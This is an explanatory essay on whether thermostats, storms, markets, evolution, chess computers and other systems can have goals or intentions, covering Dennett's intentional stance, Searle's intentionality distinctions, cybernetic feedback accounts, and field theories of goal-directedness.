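# Goal-directedness and intention in thermostats, weather, evolution, markets, ecosystems and machines

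## What intention, goal-directedness and as-if attribution mean

People often describe things without minds as if they wanted or tried to do something. A financial reporter writes that the market wants lower rates, a forecaster warns that the storm is trying to reach land, and a biologist remarks that evolution solved the problem of seeing underwater. Philosophers, biologists, economists and computer scientists have long argued over whether a thermostat, a price system or a computer program can literally have a goal, and over what anyone may conclude about it from describing it as if it had one.

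A sentence that attributes a goal to a market, a storm or evolution may not assert that it has one. "The market wants lower rates" might be an ordinary claim about people, that most traders hope for a cut, or a claim about prices, that shares would rise if the central bank cut rates. It might also mean that the market itself has a preference, separate from those of the traders, but few reporters would defend that if pressed. A forecaster who says a storm is "trying" to reach the coast probably means only that its track bends that way. "Trying" is stronger than "heading", because someone who is trying to get somewhere will usually look for another way when the road is closed, and a track on a map is no evidence of that. "Evolution found a solution" is the hardest of the three to dismiss, because solutions such as eyes that work underwater do exist and work well. Still, they arose because some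 animals left more offspring than others, whereas "found" suggests a search by somebody who would recognize the solution.

These sentences mix up intention, intentionality, goal-directedness and function. A system can have some of these without the others, and much of the confusion in this area comes from treating one as another.

### Intention and intentionality

An intention is a state of being set on doing something, and it guides action and planning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes three forms of intention. A person can intend to finish an article by the end of the month, type with the further intention of writing its opening sentence, or just type intentionally. Philosophers have had trouble explaining how these fit together, but the first, future-directed form shows most clearly why an intention is more than a wish.

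The philosopher Michael Bratman's *Two Faces of Intention* argues that human beings are planning creatures who often settle in advance what they will do, and it rejects reducing intention to a mixture of desire and belief. Wanting to do something does not settle whether to do it. Someone may want for years to learn Portuguese and still wonder whether to bother. Once she intends to learn it, she stops asking whether to and starts working out which course to take, which evenings to study, and what to give up. Bratman (1987) developed this into a theory in which intentions are elements of partial plans, which feed into further reasoning about means. By that standard, a storm has no intention of reaching land and natural selection has no intentions either, since neither has a partial plan to fill in.

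Intentionality differs from intention, despite the similar name. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, define it as aboutness, which a belief about icebergs has and an iceberg lacks. The word goes back to medieval philosophers, who took it from the Latin *intendo*, to point or aim at. Franz Brentano revived it in the 19th century and claimed that all and only mental phenomena have intentionality. He concluded that mental phenomena cannot be physical, a step many philosophers now reject. Every intention has intentionality because it is about an act, but most states with intentionality, such as a fear of spiders or the belief that Paris is crowded, are not intentions. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, capitalized the I in "Intentional" to distinguish the two, though not many writers have followed him.

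Aboutness is an odd relation because, unlike sitting next to someone, it can hold between a person and something that does not exist. A person can want a two-ton diamond though there has never been one. Dennett and Haugeland point out that what she wants cannot be the idea of the diamond, because she already has that idea.

A second oddity, which philosophers use as a test, is that replacing a name with another name for the same person can turn a true sentence about someone's hopes, beliefs or wants into a false one. Suppose that Jones, unknown to everyone, is the Mad Strangler. If Anna is sitting next to Jones, she is sitting next to the Mad Strangler, whatever she thinks. But if she hopes that Jones will marry her sister, it does not follow that she hopes the Mad Strangler will. In an ordinary sentence, a name only has to pick somebody out, so any other name for the same person will serve.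 After "hopes that", "believes that" or "wants", the name also conveys how Anna thinks of him, and she has never connected her two ways of thinking of this man. W. V. O. Quine called such contexts referentially opaque. Intentional action works similarly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Donald Davidson held that an action is something an agent does that was intentional under some description. A clerk may intentionally shred the top sheet on a pile without intentionally shredding the only copy of a will, even if the top sheet is that copy.

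A storm that is heading for Havana is heading for the capital of Cuba. No fact about the storm could make it true that it is trying to reach one but not the other, so there is nothing in the storm for the word "trying" to describe. The distinction does apply to the traders, who can want a rate cut without wanting the event that will wreck the currency, even if the cut turns out to be that event.

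This test calls for caution because it classifies sentences, and a speaker can put any subject in front of "wants". Dennett treats Intentionality as a feature of language for this reason. The test does reliably identify a style of theory. Classical economics, with its rational agents, relies on opaque vocabulary, and physics apparently does not. Quine concluded that theories of the opaque kind were bankrupt. Dennett and Haugeland answer that purely behavioral and physiological replacements have so far failed to account for intelligent activity, and that words like "perceived" and "intended" keep reappearing in them.

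### Goals and functions

Goal-directedness is behavior that tends toward some outcome across varied starting points and disturbances. Whether it requires anything more is disputed. A dog that wants a ball on the far side of a fence will run left if the gate is on the left and right if it is on the right. Reaching the same outcome by different routes is called plasticity. If someone drags the dog back by the collar and lets go, it sets off again, which is called persistence. An observer can check for both without knowing what, if anything, the dog is thinking, so many writers have hoped to base an account of goals on them.

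A function is what a thing or a part of it is for. A corkscrew has a function even though it doesn't pursue anything. A function also gives us a standard for judging how well a thing works. A bent corkscrew is still for drawing corks, but it does so badly. Teleology is explaining something by the end it serves, and talk of functions is its most widely accepted form.

For artifacts, the standard for what counts as an error seems to come from the purposes of the people who use them. Dennett and Haugeland describe a soft-drink machine built to accept American quarters and then shipped to Panama. For some years, American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboa coins from the same metal stock as quarters, so the machine cannot tell the two apart. Accepting a quarter-balboa is an error in the United States but correct in Panama, where accepting an American quarter is the error, even though nothing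 inside the machine has changed.

It is much less clear for hearts and wings. John Searle holds that a heart has no functions beyond its causal relations, and that biologists who speak of its function are picking out the effects that people value. Dennett (1993), in *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind*, objected that a biologist who says an eagle's wings are for flying would then be no closer to the truth than one who says they are racks for displaying feathers. This uncomfortable result shows how readily a disagreement about minds extends to biology.

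### Dennett's three stances

Someone makes an as-if attribution when they say that a system acts as though it had goals or beliefs, without claiming that it has them. Daniel Dennett has done much to explain how such attributions work. His standard example, from his 1971 paper, is a person playing chess against a computer and trying to guess its next move.

Someone trying to predict a chess computer's next move could take what Dennett calls the physical stance. She would find out the machine's exact physical state and use the laws of nature to trace the electrical energy through the circuits until a move came out. This would work in principle, but Dennett calls it a herculean labor. People do usually predict breakdowns this way, though ("nothing will happen, because it isn't plugged in"). She could instead take the design stance, assume that each part does its job, and work through the program's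 instructions. This is easier, and people do it all the time, as when a typist expects the bell to ring near the margin without knowing what the bell is made of. But by 1971 the best chess programs were already too complex for even their designers to follow in this way.

Her best hope is the intentional stance. She assumes that the machine is rational, meaning only that its design is the best one for its goals, and asks what move would be best given those goals (checkmate, winning pieces, defense), the constraints (the rules and the starting position) and the information it has. That information may include more than the position of the pieces, such as a record of her weakness for exchanging knights and bishops, which she should allow for. Her prediction can fail if she has the goals wrong, if no single move is best, or if the machine is better than she is at finding the best move. Dennett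 defends the stance because it still works often enough to be useful when nothing else is manageable.

Dennett's definition of an intentional system claims only that ascribing beliefs and desires to the system will explain and predict what it does. He wrote that it "does not say that Intentional systems really have beliefs and desires", so the opponent need not decide whether the chess computer really believes that her queen is exposed. She can speak of its beliefs, or of an information store and goal specifications, and make the same predictions. She can also adopt the intentional stance without any view on what the machine is made of, whether it is conscious, or whether it belongs to the community of moral agents. Her choice is practical, since she will lose if she refuses to adopt the stance. Someone redesigning the machine will prefer the design stance, and someone repairing it will prefer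 the physical stance, but none of these people contradicts the others.

Attributing beliefs to a system because they help predict what it does reveals little about its internal processes. Stephen Stich (2011) illustrates this in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* with Dennett's example of a woman, Mary, and two robots, Ruth and Sally. Ruth's internal processes match Mary's as closely as one likes, while Sally's program reaches the same outputs by a quite different route. At the level of everyday action, any belief that helps to predict what Mary does helps equally to predict what Ruth and Sally do.

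Stich also makes the serious objection that people are not ideally rational, and everyone knows it. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives the wrong change, Dennett's procedure would have the customer first look for an odd belief or motive, such as the belief that quarters are worth 23 cents. In practice, the customer first thinks that the boy is bad at sums. If having beliefs means being rational, even ordinary mistakes become hard to describe. This objection seems right, but it weakens the stance more as an account of human belief than as a method for beating a chess program.

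By the 1970s critics could fairly ask whether all this made belief a convenient fiction. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) gives Dennett's fullest answer. Anyone can transmit a frame of 900 black or white dots by listing every dot, which takes 900 bits. Dennett calls this list the bit map. If the dots form five black bars with some stray specks, it is shorter to send "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for these dots". If the dots are pure noise, no description is more efficient than the bit map. Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the bit map, whether or not anybody has thought of it.

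He then moves to the Game of Life, a grid invented by the mathematician John Conway in which each square is on or off and follows the same rule. A square with exactly two neighbors on stays as it is, one with exactly three comes on, and any other goes off. Someone who knows the rule can predict every future state of the grid perfectly. Moving shapes on this grid can also form a universal computer, using roughly ten trillion squares, and the computer can play chess. An observer who recognizes this can stop calculating trillions of squares through hundreds of thousands of steps and ask what White's best move is. She will sometimes be wrong, but she avoids an enormous amount of calculation, and it would be strange to say that she made up the pattern that let her do so.

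Dennett calls this view mild realism. It holds that beliefs are about as real as centers of gravity and need not correspond to separate items in the head. Folk psychology (the everyday practice of explaining people by their beliefs and desires) identifies a pattern in what people do. Dennett contrasts it with astrology, noting that people have grown rich by selling astrological patterns but never by betting on them.

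This means as-if attributions can be right or wrong. Saying "the market wants lower rates" is useful if it helps a listener anticipate next week's prices, but it adds nothing if it only redescribes yesterday's close. A short description isn't enough to justify talk of wanting, though, because many things can be described briefly without mentioning desire. An equation for a falling body, for example, is much shorter than a bit map of its fall. A real pattern justifies the vocabulary of wanting only when that vocabulary saves work compared with the physical and design descriptions, and how much it saves depends partly on who is predicting.

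### Searle's threefold division

Searle thinks Dennett has left out what matters. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he starts from three sentences about thirst. Someone who has had nothing to drink all day says that he is thirsty, that the lawn is thirsty, and that *j'ai grand soif* is French for "I am very thirsty".

Searle's remark about himself is true because he has a conscious feeling, which has intentionality because it involves a desire to drink. He calls this intrinsic intentionality, meaning only that it is real intentionality. He regards it as a biological feature of humans and some other animals, and denies that it is mysterious or beyond science. The French sentence also literally means something, but its intentionality is derived from how French speakers use it, and the same marks might have meant something else or nothing. The lawn has no intentionality, but people describe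 it as if it were thirsty because it is in a condition in which a person would be. Searle insists that this as-if intentionality is not a further kind of intentionality.

He does not object to the way people talk about lawns. He himself says that his thermostat perceives changes in temperature and that his carburetor knows when to enrich the mixture. The mistake is to take such remarks literally, or to think that studying when people make them reveals what intentionality is.

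Searle's main reason for drawing the distinction is that anyone who denies it has to say that everything is mental. Everything in the universe behaves with some regularity, so everything behaves as if it were following a rule or carrying out a project, even a dropped stone that "wants" to reach the center of the earth. He also cites a medical paper that calls the gut a highly intelligent organ with developed powers of decision. He asks whether anybody really believes that there is no difference in principle between the gut brain and the brain. Dennett complained in his review that he had raised and rebutted a version of the regularity argument a dozen years earlier.

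Searle applied the division to chess in a 1999 essay for The New York Review of Books, after IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov. He wrote that Kasparov was literally playing chess and that nothing remotely like that happened inside the computer. Deep Blue examined some 200 million positions a second. It scored each final position with a function that had about 8,000 factors, by IBM's account, then selected the symbol for the move that led to the highest score. The symbols stood for knights and bishops only because the programmers used them that way, and they could equally have stood for dance steps. Searle imagined a man who knows no chess, locked in a room with a rule book, who receives meaningless marks, looks them up and passes other marks out. With a good enough book he wins games while understanding nothing about chess, and Searle argues that a computer running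 the same program understands no more than he does.

In his terms, Deep Blue's internal symbols have derived intentionality, because they really represent the board for the people who built it, while its desire to win is merely as-if.

### Where Dennett and Searle disagree

Little of the disagreement between Dennett and Searle concerns the chess computer itself. Both accept that an opponent may usefully describe it as wanting to win. In 1971 Dennett called its rationality "pinched and artificial", and he did not claim that it was conscious. He could also accept every step of Searle's account of the scoring function, which is a description from the design stance. The engineers designed the function to give good positions high scores, which partly explains why the intentional stance works.

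Searle and Dennett disagree about whether anything is left to find out once we have the interpretation that best predicts a system's behavior. Searle thinks there is still a fact about whether the system really has the belief, and that Kasparov does and Deep Blue doesn't. Dennett thinks there is no further fact in either case. His cautious sentence of 1971 can mislead here, because it suggests that real beliefs are something else, which the computer might lack. He rejected that idea in a later essay, "True Believers". In a passage that *Grokking the Intentional Stance* reproduces, he wrote that to be a true believer is just to be a system whose behavior the intentional strategy reliably predicts. He later argued that human intentionality is itself derived.

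Each position has a price. Searle ties intrinsic intentionality to consciousness: a state that could never in principle become conscious is not about anything. Dennett asks what a biologist should then say about a spider, one of whose nerve states seems to represent where the fly is and another the best route to it. If spiders are conscious, this may be literally true. If they are not, it is a figure of speech, and Searle allows nothing in between, while admitting that he has no idea whether fleas or snails are conscious. Searle can reply that a fact may exist although nobody knows how to check it, which is fair, but it leaves the biologist with no way to tell which kind of sentence she has written. Paul Churchland, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books, pressed a different point: Searle's reason for thinking that conscious states cannot simply be brain states assumes what it sets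 out to prove. (Churchland also conceded that critics of Searle's earlier argument about symbols had never agreed on where exactly it went wrong.)

Dennett imagines two acquaintances of a woman named Ella who interpret her beliefs and desires differently. Both interpretations predict her behavior well over the years, and both sometimes fail, but they differ on whether she will take her own life. Dennett holds that even once the outcome is known, there may be no deeper fact about which interpretation described her real state of mind, a conclusion that is much easier to accept about a chess program than about oneself.

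This dispute makes little practical difference for a storm. Dennett would say that we can predict a storm better with meteorology than by attributing desires to it, and Searle would say that such attributions are metaphors. The dispute begins to matter when a system's behavior is rich enough that the intentional stance helps predict it, and nobody knows what to look for beyond that behavior.

### What an attribution might license

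Even someone who has taken a side needs to know what an attribution entitles a speaker to. It might entitle them to any of four things, and an attribution that is good enough for one may be useless for another.

Prediction is the least demanding use of as-if attribution. When a chess player says of a program, "It wants my queen, so it will take the bait," the attribution succeeds if the program takes the bait.

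Explaining an event takes more than predicting it, since a falling barometer predicts a storm without explaining it. "The restaurant filled up because people wanted a free lunch" does explain something. Dennett uses a similar case to argue that intentional patterns play a causal role. A sign reading "Free Lunch" will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and its meaning accounts for the crowd better than its color or lettering does. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* gives a related defense, that explaining an animal's action by its desire for food groups the action with other things the animal does for food, a grouping that a chemical account would miss.

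An attribution may also support holding someone responsible, as in "He saw the red light and chose not to clear the building". Moral evaluation deals mainly with intentional actions, according to the Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention*, though people also blame a drunk driver for an injury he never intended. Attributions that assume perfect rationality are a poor basis for holding people responsible. Stich describes a safety engineer, Oscar, whose data logically implied that his plant was about to explode. The implication depended on a theorem that nobody proved until six months after the accident. An ideally rational system would have known about the danger, because it believes everything that follows from its beliefs. Oscar did not know, and it would be unjust to blame him.

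The remaining use concerns moral standing, which something has if its interests count for their own sake. If a dog is thirsty, its owner has a reason to give it water for the dog's sake. He may water his lawn just as quickly when told it is "thirsty", but he would not wrong the grass by replacing it with gravel.

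## The thermostat and the homing torpedo: purpose as feedback

A thermostat responds to a cold room by turning on the heat, while a "thirsty" lawn does nothing to get water. An old-fashioned wall thermostat contains a strip of two metals bonded together. The metals expand and shrink at different rates, so the strip bends as the air around it cools. If the dial is set to 65 degrees and the temperature falls a little below that, the strip bends far enough to close a switch, and the furnace comes on. The furnace warms the air, which warms the strip, and the strip straightens until the switch opens and the furnace goes off.

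Engineers call this a feedback loop because the device's output, heat, affects its input, the temperature of the strip. A timer that ran the furnace for twenty minutes in every hour would have no such loop, so it would overheat the room on a mild day and leave it cold if somebody opened a window. The thermostat copes with an open window, even though no part of it detects windows, because the strip stays cold longer and so the furnace runs longer. In *Teleology*, a short philosophy book, Tugby counts thermostats as arguably goal-directed for this sort of reason. On his view, the strip has the function of gauging temperature only because it contributes to a goal of the whole system.

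### Purpose as the correction of error

The best-known attempt to explain purpose in terms of feedback is *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow had been trying during the war to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, they turned what they had learned into a general classification of behavior. The paper helped to found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things.

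Rosenblueth and colleagues called behavior purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the behaving object stands in some definite relation to another object or event. They admitted that "may be interpreted" was vague but used examples to show that the distinction was still useful. Engineers design a roulette wheel to move without purpose. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its hands are not moving toward any final condition. A gun can fire at random as easily as at a target. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is purposeful because its own workings direct it to the ship.

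Negative feedback makes this possible. At each moment, the torpedo's error, its distance from the right course, controls how it steers, and the correction shrinks as the error does. (Positive feedback, as in some amplifiers, adds to the input and corrects nothing.) "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" states that all purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feedback, yet its classification includes purposeful behavior without it. For example, a snake strikes at a frog so fast that nothing it sees after the start could alter the strike. The paper reserves the word "teleological" for behavior that the remaining error controls along the way.

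Teleology was distrusted because it seemed to make a later event the cause of an earlier one. On the feedback account, the torpedo's rudder turns because of sound arriving now, not because of the explosion at the end of its run, so a machine can be both purposeful and fully deterministic.

The paper's most persuasive passage compares a faulty machine with patients who have disease of the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. If a machine steering toward a moving light turns too far when the light moves, it gets a stronger signal to turn back, turns too far again, and swings more and more widely until it misses. The patients do much the same with a glass of water. They have no obvious trouble at rest, but as the glass nears the mouth the hand swings more and more, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback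 in purposeful movement. This explanation requires the movement to have a goal, because a hand can overshoot only if there is a point where it should have stopped.

### Missing objects and surplus goals

The 1943 paper describes feedback as using "signals from the goal". That suits a torpedo, which picks up the noise of a real ship. The standard objection, which goes back to Taylor's *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), is that people can search for things that do not exist. An explorer might spend years looking for a lost city that nobody ever built. Her search plainly has a purpose, but no signals reach her from the city, and there is no distance between them for her to reduce.

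A defender of the feedback account can answer part of this objection. When a room is at 60 degrees, there is no 65-degree room to send signals either. The thermostat works because the dial sets a standard and the bend of the strip registers how far the air is from it. Toward the end of their paper, Rosenblueth and colleagues define the error as the difference between an object's present state and the final state interpreted as its purpose. This definition fits the thermostat well enough, but not the explorer, whose standard is her idea of the city. Her idea is about something that does not exist, as is a person's wish for a two-ton diamond, and feedback alone does not explain how that is possible.

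The philosopher Israel Scheffler added a second difficulty, which *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) sets out in detail. A cat crouches in front of a mousehole, but no mouse comes out. Everyone assumes the cat is after a mouse, but the crouching alone is also consistent with its being after a bird. If the cat never reaches a goal, an observer who sees only its movements seems unable to say which goal it had.

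More than one goal can be attributed even to a thermostat. If someone puts a lamp under it, its sensing strip stays warm while the room gets cold. An observer could say that the thermostat has failed to keep the room at 65 degrees, or that it has succeeded in keeping its strip at that temperature. The feedback loop works the same way under both descriptions. Yin's *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, a later defense of the feedback approach, describes organisms as collections of feedback systems that control their own perceptual inputs, which favors the second description. Someone who wants the room warm will favor the first.

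If we use the designer's intention to determine a machine's purpose, then, as Tugby notes, we explain one teleological notion by another, when the aim was to do without them. Rosenblueth and Wiener raised a further objection in 1950. They pointed out that someone might design a weapon that, contrary to the designer's intentions, is organized to kill innocent people. Anyone trying to avoid the weapon would need to know what it homes on, and could not learn that from the designer's intentions.

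### Persistence and plasticity

Gerd Sommerhoff in 1950 and Ernest Nagel in 1961 tried to describe goal-directed systems in terms that apply to both organisms and machines. Their accounts rest on plasticity and persistence, the two features of a dog's pursuit of a ball behind a fence. In the body's regulation of water, for example, the kidneys take water out of the blood and the muscles release water into it. If a person drinks a lot or sweats heavily, both rates change until the blood is again about 90 percent water. This description doesn't refer to wants or intentions, and a physiologist can check every part of it.

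It does rely on the system's success, which brings back the problem of the cat waiting for a mouse that never appears. The obvious repair is to identify the cat's goal by what it would have done if a mouse had appeared, which is chase it and keep chasing it when it dodged. But this test can give the wrong goal. Scheffler had seen that the cat would also have gone after a bowl of cream if one had appeared, so the test counts cream as a goal even if the cat was not waiting for cream. The test can also miss the goal the cat did have. In an example of Tugby's, the owner would have come in with some salmon just as the mouse appeared, and the cat would have lost interest in the mouse, even though it had been waiting for one.

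Adding "unless something gets in the way" doesn't solve the problem. Nobody can list everything that might get in the way, and if an obstacle is just whatever stops the cat from catching the mouse, the claim amounts to "the cat would catch the mouse unless it didn't". Tugby sees the same pattern in failed attempts to define fragility by what would happen if someone struck a glass. He takes seriously the idea that goal-directedness is a real property of some systems, which explains what they would do but does not reduce to it. The failure matters less to someone who only wants to predict the cat, because "it will go for a mouse unless something better turns up" is still a good rule of thumb even though it is useless as a definition.

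A marble in a bowl raises the opposite problem, because it passes a test that it ought to fail. It ends up at the bottom wherever it is released, and rolls back if nudged. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau examines several of Nagel's attempts to exclude such things. Nagel required that the variables governing a goal-directed system be independent of each other, which rules out a simple pendulum. Bedau replies with a pendulum on a rubber band, whose length changes with temperature regardless of gravity. If two independent forces must restore the system to its goal, he gives the pendulum a steel bob and puts a magnet underneath, though no one would think the magnet had given it a purpose.

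Nagel's most interesting repair concerned the Watt governor, a pair of arms on a spindle that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. The arms spread as the engine speeds up, which reduces the steam. If an engineer disconnects the governor, the arms can have any spread at any engine speed. Nagel concluded that in a goal-directed system the balance between disturbance and correction must come from how the system is put together, and not from laws of nature alone. But a marble in a bowl also meets this condition, because it stops returning to the bottom if the bowl is broken. Bedau blames the whole series of failures on the attempt to define goals without mentioning value. That diagnosis would fit the kidneys, which benefit the organism, better than it fits a torpedo.

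### Guidance from a surrounding field

Gunnar Babcock and Daniel McShea, researchers at Duke University, accept the marble as goal-directed. In their field theory, which McShea first proposed in 2012, they treat persistence and plasticity as symptoms of goal-directedness and look for the arrangement that produces them. In *An externalist teleology* (2021), they argue that a goal-directed thing typically sits inside a larger physical structure, a field, that guides it. The torpedo moves within the sound spreading from the ship. If a current drags it off course, it is still within the sound and can find its way back, and it can start from any point the sound reaches. Its electronics are essential, but they contain no information about where the ship is.

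Young sunflowers turn during the day to follow the sun. The plant has genes and growth mechanisms that tilt it, and even a daily internal rhythm, but sunflowers in a greenhouse with a fixed light source stop swinging from east to west. Babcock and McShea take this to show that the inner mechanisms make turning possible while the light determines which way the plant turns.

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* is a better test, because it finds food without steering toward it. It swims in a straight run, tumbles at random, then runs in a new direction. Babcock and McShea describe in *Agency as Internal Control* how its runs are longer where food is more concentrated, so on average it moves toward the food. Without a gradient, it keeps running and tumbling but has no overall direction. Predicting its path therefore requires knowing where the food is, which even a full description of its machinery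 would leave out.

This is a good argument that the field is necessary, but a weaker one that guidance always comes from outside. Food can guide a bacterium only if the bacterium has mechanisms that respond to it, and the same light can attract one organism and repel another. Babcock and McShea consider an organism that moves toward light when young and away from it later, after a genetic switch. They answer that two systems are involved, with the light guiding the organism and some larger field in the body probably guiding the switch. That may be so, but the light alone still doesn't explain why the organism approaches it. Similarly, the air around a thermostat determines whether the strip is cold, but the target of 65 degrees is set on the dial. A defender could reply that the goal-directed thing is the air, which the surrounding house, including the furnace and thermostat, keeps near 65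 degrees. This saves the theory but changes the subject from the thermostat to the air.

### Does field theory exclude anything?

Almost any larger thing that encloses a smaller one can be a field. Babcock and McShea's examples include the wall of a balloon, which confines the gas inside it, and the laws and customs that govern paying for gum at a gas station. Elsewhere they count a rock falling down a well as minimally goal-directed, since gravity directs it to the bottom. They also extend the theory to evolutionary trends, with ecology as the field.

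The theory excludes some cases. When one billiard ball strikes another, neither encloses the other, and the collision does not make the second ball return to a course or reach the same place from different starts. A bacterium wandering in water without a gradient is not pursuing food at that moment either. But the marble and the rock, which Nagel had been trying to exclude, still count as goal-directed. Babcock and McShea (2023) reply in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept* that goal-directedness comes in degrees, with a ball in a bowl near the bottom of the scale, and that their concept of a field is no more permissive than the ordinary concept of a mechanism.

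The comparison is fair but limited. Saying that a device has a mechanism tells us little about it, and saying that it has a goal now tells us about as little. Babcock and McShea also say that the theory explains goal-directedness where we observe it but does not predict whether a given thing will show it. Predicting that requires studying what is inside the thing.

They also distinguish having a goal from being an agent. A thing is an agent to the extent that the fields guiding it are inside it, so a rock has almost no agency and a bacterium has some. They welcome the odd result that a bacterium has more agency when it swims aimlessly outside a food gradient and starves than when it follows one.

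Two swimmers illustrate the distinction. A rip current carries one away from the beach as she struggles to get back, while the other swims out to escape some noisy children. According to Babcock and McShea, both movements are goal-directed, but only the second is the swimmer's own doing. Most people would say the first swimmer's goal is the beach. The theory treats her movement as directed away from the beach, because that is where the current takes her. This seems a serious problem for the theory, since she is the one who would keep heading for the beach if the current did not prevent it.

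Babcock and McShea apply the same scheme to human intentions. A person who intends to buy bread thinks about the bakery, then her car keys, then the traffic, and then a friend phones for twenty minutes. The intention keeps nudging her thoughts back to bread, as an electric field nudges a charged particle. Borrowing from David Hume's view that reason alone never moves anyone to act, they argue that the intention is literally a larger structure in the brain or body that surrounds conscious thought. Intentions also have outer fields, such as the smell of the bakery, an advertisement, or a fall in mortgage rates that makes many people decide to buy a home.

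The bread example captures something true about how intentions persist. But the physical claim is speculative, and the authors concede that neuroscience can't yet explain much about how such states connect with thought. They also group intentions with wants, urges and emotions as states of feeling that push us one way or another. Bratman's planner wanted to learn Portuguese for years before she decided to do it, so she had the push all along but lacked the decision. It is hard to see which field the decision would be.

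### Bennett's unity condition

In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett asks the narrower question of when we may explain a thing's behavior by what it wants and thinks. Dennett was willing to say that a thermostat closed its switch because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees, wanted it to be at 65, and thought that closing the switch would warm it. Bennett grants the analogy between the thermostat and an animal, but he thinks such explanations are justified only if they unite episodes that would otherwise have nothing relevant in common. He calls this the unity condition.

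The thermostat fails this test. Its switch closes each time because the strip has cooled and bent. Once we know this, we know what all the closings have in common, and adding that the thermostat wanted warmth doesn't group them any better.

Some animals would fail too. Bennett imagines one that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a trace of a certain chemical in the water. Because a single kind of stimulus produces a single kind of movement, we can explain the behavior without saying that the animal wants anything. Another animal might dig for food in one place, climb for it in another and lie in wait in a third, in response to different sights, sounds and smells. Its situations have in common only that it can do something in each of them to get food, and its movements only that they tend to bring it food. Since we cannot say what unites the situations or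 the movements without mentioning food, we may say that the animal wants it.

Animals make mistakes, so Bennett adds that the situation need only seem to the animal like ones in which food is available. This lets us say that an animal that snaps at a drifting piece of bark was trying to catch a fly. His rule also helps to choose between goals. Suppose Scheffler's cat has spent its evenings at holes, woodpiles and a gap under the shed, all of which have mice living in them. The goal of catching mice explains why the cat sits in these places, while the goal of getting cream does not, even though the cat would still drink cream.

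By this standard, the torpedo, the sunflower and the bacterium are much like the thermostat, at least if a simple rule such as "turn toward the louder side" covers each of them. This need not contradict Rosenblueth and colleagues, who can say that a torpedo has a purpose without saying that it has thoughts. Bennett's condition depends on how complex and varied the behavior is, so it does not exclude machines as such. It is a matter of degree, but a thermostat's behavior is too simple to meet it at all.

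A more elaborate heating controller might still count as goal-directed, such as one that can run an office building's boiler or heat pump, move the blinds, and open or shut the vents. Before dawn on Monday it starts the boiler because frost is forecast. At noon it raises the blinds to let in the sun. On Tuesday the boiler breaks down, so it starts the heat pump and closes the vents to the empty rooms. Each time, the controller could do something to keep the offices near 65 degrees, and did it, though the episodes have no stimulus or movement in common. Someone who knows this can predict that it will keep the building warm somehow, much as Bennett predicts of an animal that "It will go after that rabbit somehow".

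How well that prediction holds up depends on how the controller works. It may contain only a list of forty rules, each linking one reading to one action. The rules then share a goal because the engineers had it in mind when they wrote them, and the prediction will fail if someone wedges a fire door open and no rule covers it. Or the controller may estimate the temperature that would follow from each available action and choose the action that comes closest to 65. It can then cope with combinations of conditions that no engineer foresaw, and if it heats the building for a forecast frost that never comes, it has in a clear sense made a mistake.

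The second controller also has a single mechanism behind everything it does, as a skeptic will point out: it estimates, compares and chooses. But we can't describe its rule without mentioning the result it selects for, whereas a bending strip closes a switch whatever happens next, so we can describe it without mentioning warm rooms. An engineer with the code may prefer "target" and "estimate" to "wants" and "thinks", and those plainer words may well be enough for a machine that pursues only one thing. A tenant without the code, who sees the blinds up, the vents shut and the heat pump running, can still work out that the purpose of all this is to control the temperature.

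## Rivers, storms and falling stones: can anything be described as having a goal?

A tenant who works out that a heating controller's purpose is to keep the offices warm can predict that it will cope somehow with a broken boiler. Saying that a river is trying to reach the sea probably teaches us nothing, though the river does some of the same things. Its water reaches the sea from thousands of different hillsides (plasticity), and if a landslide blocks the valley, the water rises until it spills over or cuts a way around (persistence). Babcock and McShea's field theory would count the river as goal-directed, with gravity as the field.

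Searle has used the example of water running downhill. The water behaves as if it wanted to get to the bottom and had worked out the easiest way there from the slope of the ground and the size of the rocks. If behaving like that were enough for having a mind, water would have a mind, and so would everything else, by the same reasoning that he applied to a dropped stone.

In *The Explanation of Cognition*, Searle (1997) analyzed a falling stone the way cognitive scientists analyze brains. He used the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the task a system performs, the algorithm it uses and the hardware that runs the algorithm. In this analysis, the stone's task is to reach the ground in the right time, which means computing the distance fallen, s = ½gt². Its algorithm matches distances to times, and its hardware is rock, earth and air. If this is enough to make the stone an information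 processor, then everything is an information processor.

Cognitive scientists reply that a computation can describe the stone without the stone carrying it out, because a stone contains no symbols for a computation to work on. Searle agrees about the stone, but he thinks a pocket calculator contains no symbols either until somebody reads its electrical states as numbers. A climber can use a stone as a computer in much the same way, without changing anything about the stone, by dropping it from a cliff and timing the fall. If the fall takes three seconds, she can conclude that the cliff is about 44 meters high.

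On Searle's account, no rule guides the stone. When he drives in Britain, he follows the rule "drive on the left". Because British cars have the steering wheel on the right, he would drive the same way if he followed the rule of keeping the wheel nearest the center line. Both rules predict his driving, but he follows only the first, and its content helps cause him to drive as he does. The law of falling bodies also predicts the stone's fall, but it only describes the fall and doesn't cause it.

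This argument works against anyone who thinks that wanting something is no more than being describable as wanting it, but such people are hard to find. Johnson-Laird notes in *Dennett's Ark*, a review of one of Dennett's books, that even Dennett takes the physical stance toward the weather. Dennett also suspected that Searle prefers simple cases because Searle has to deny that as-if intentionality could ever add up to real intentionality. A river is about as simple as a case can be, so it tells us little about a spider or a bacterium.

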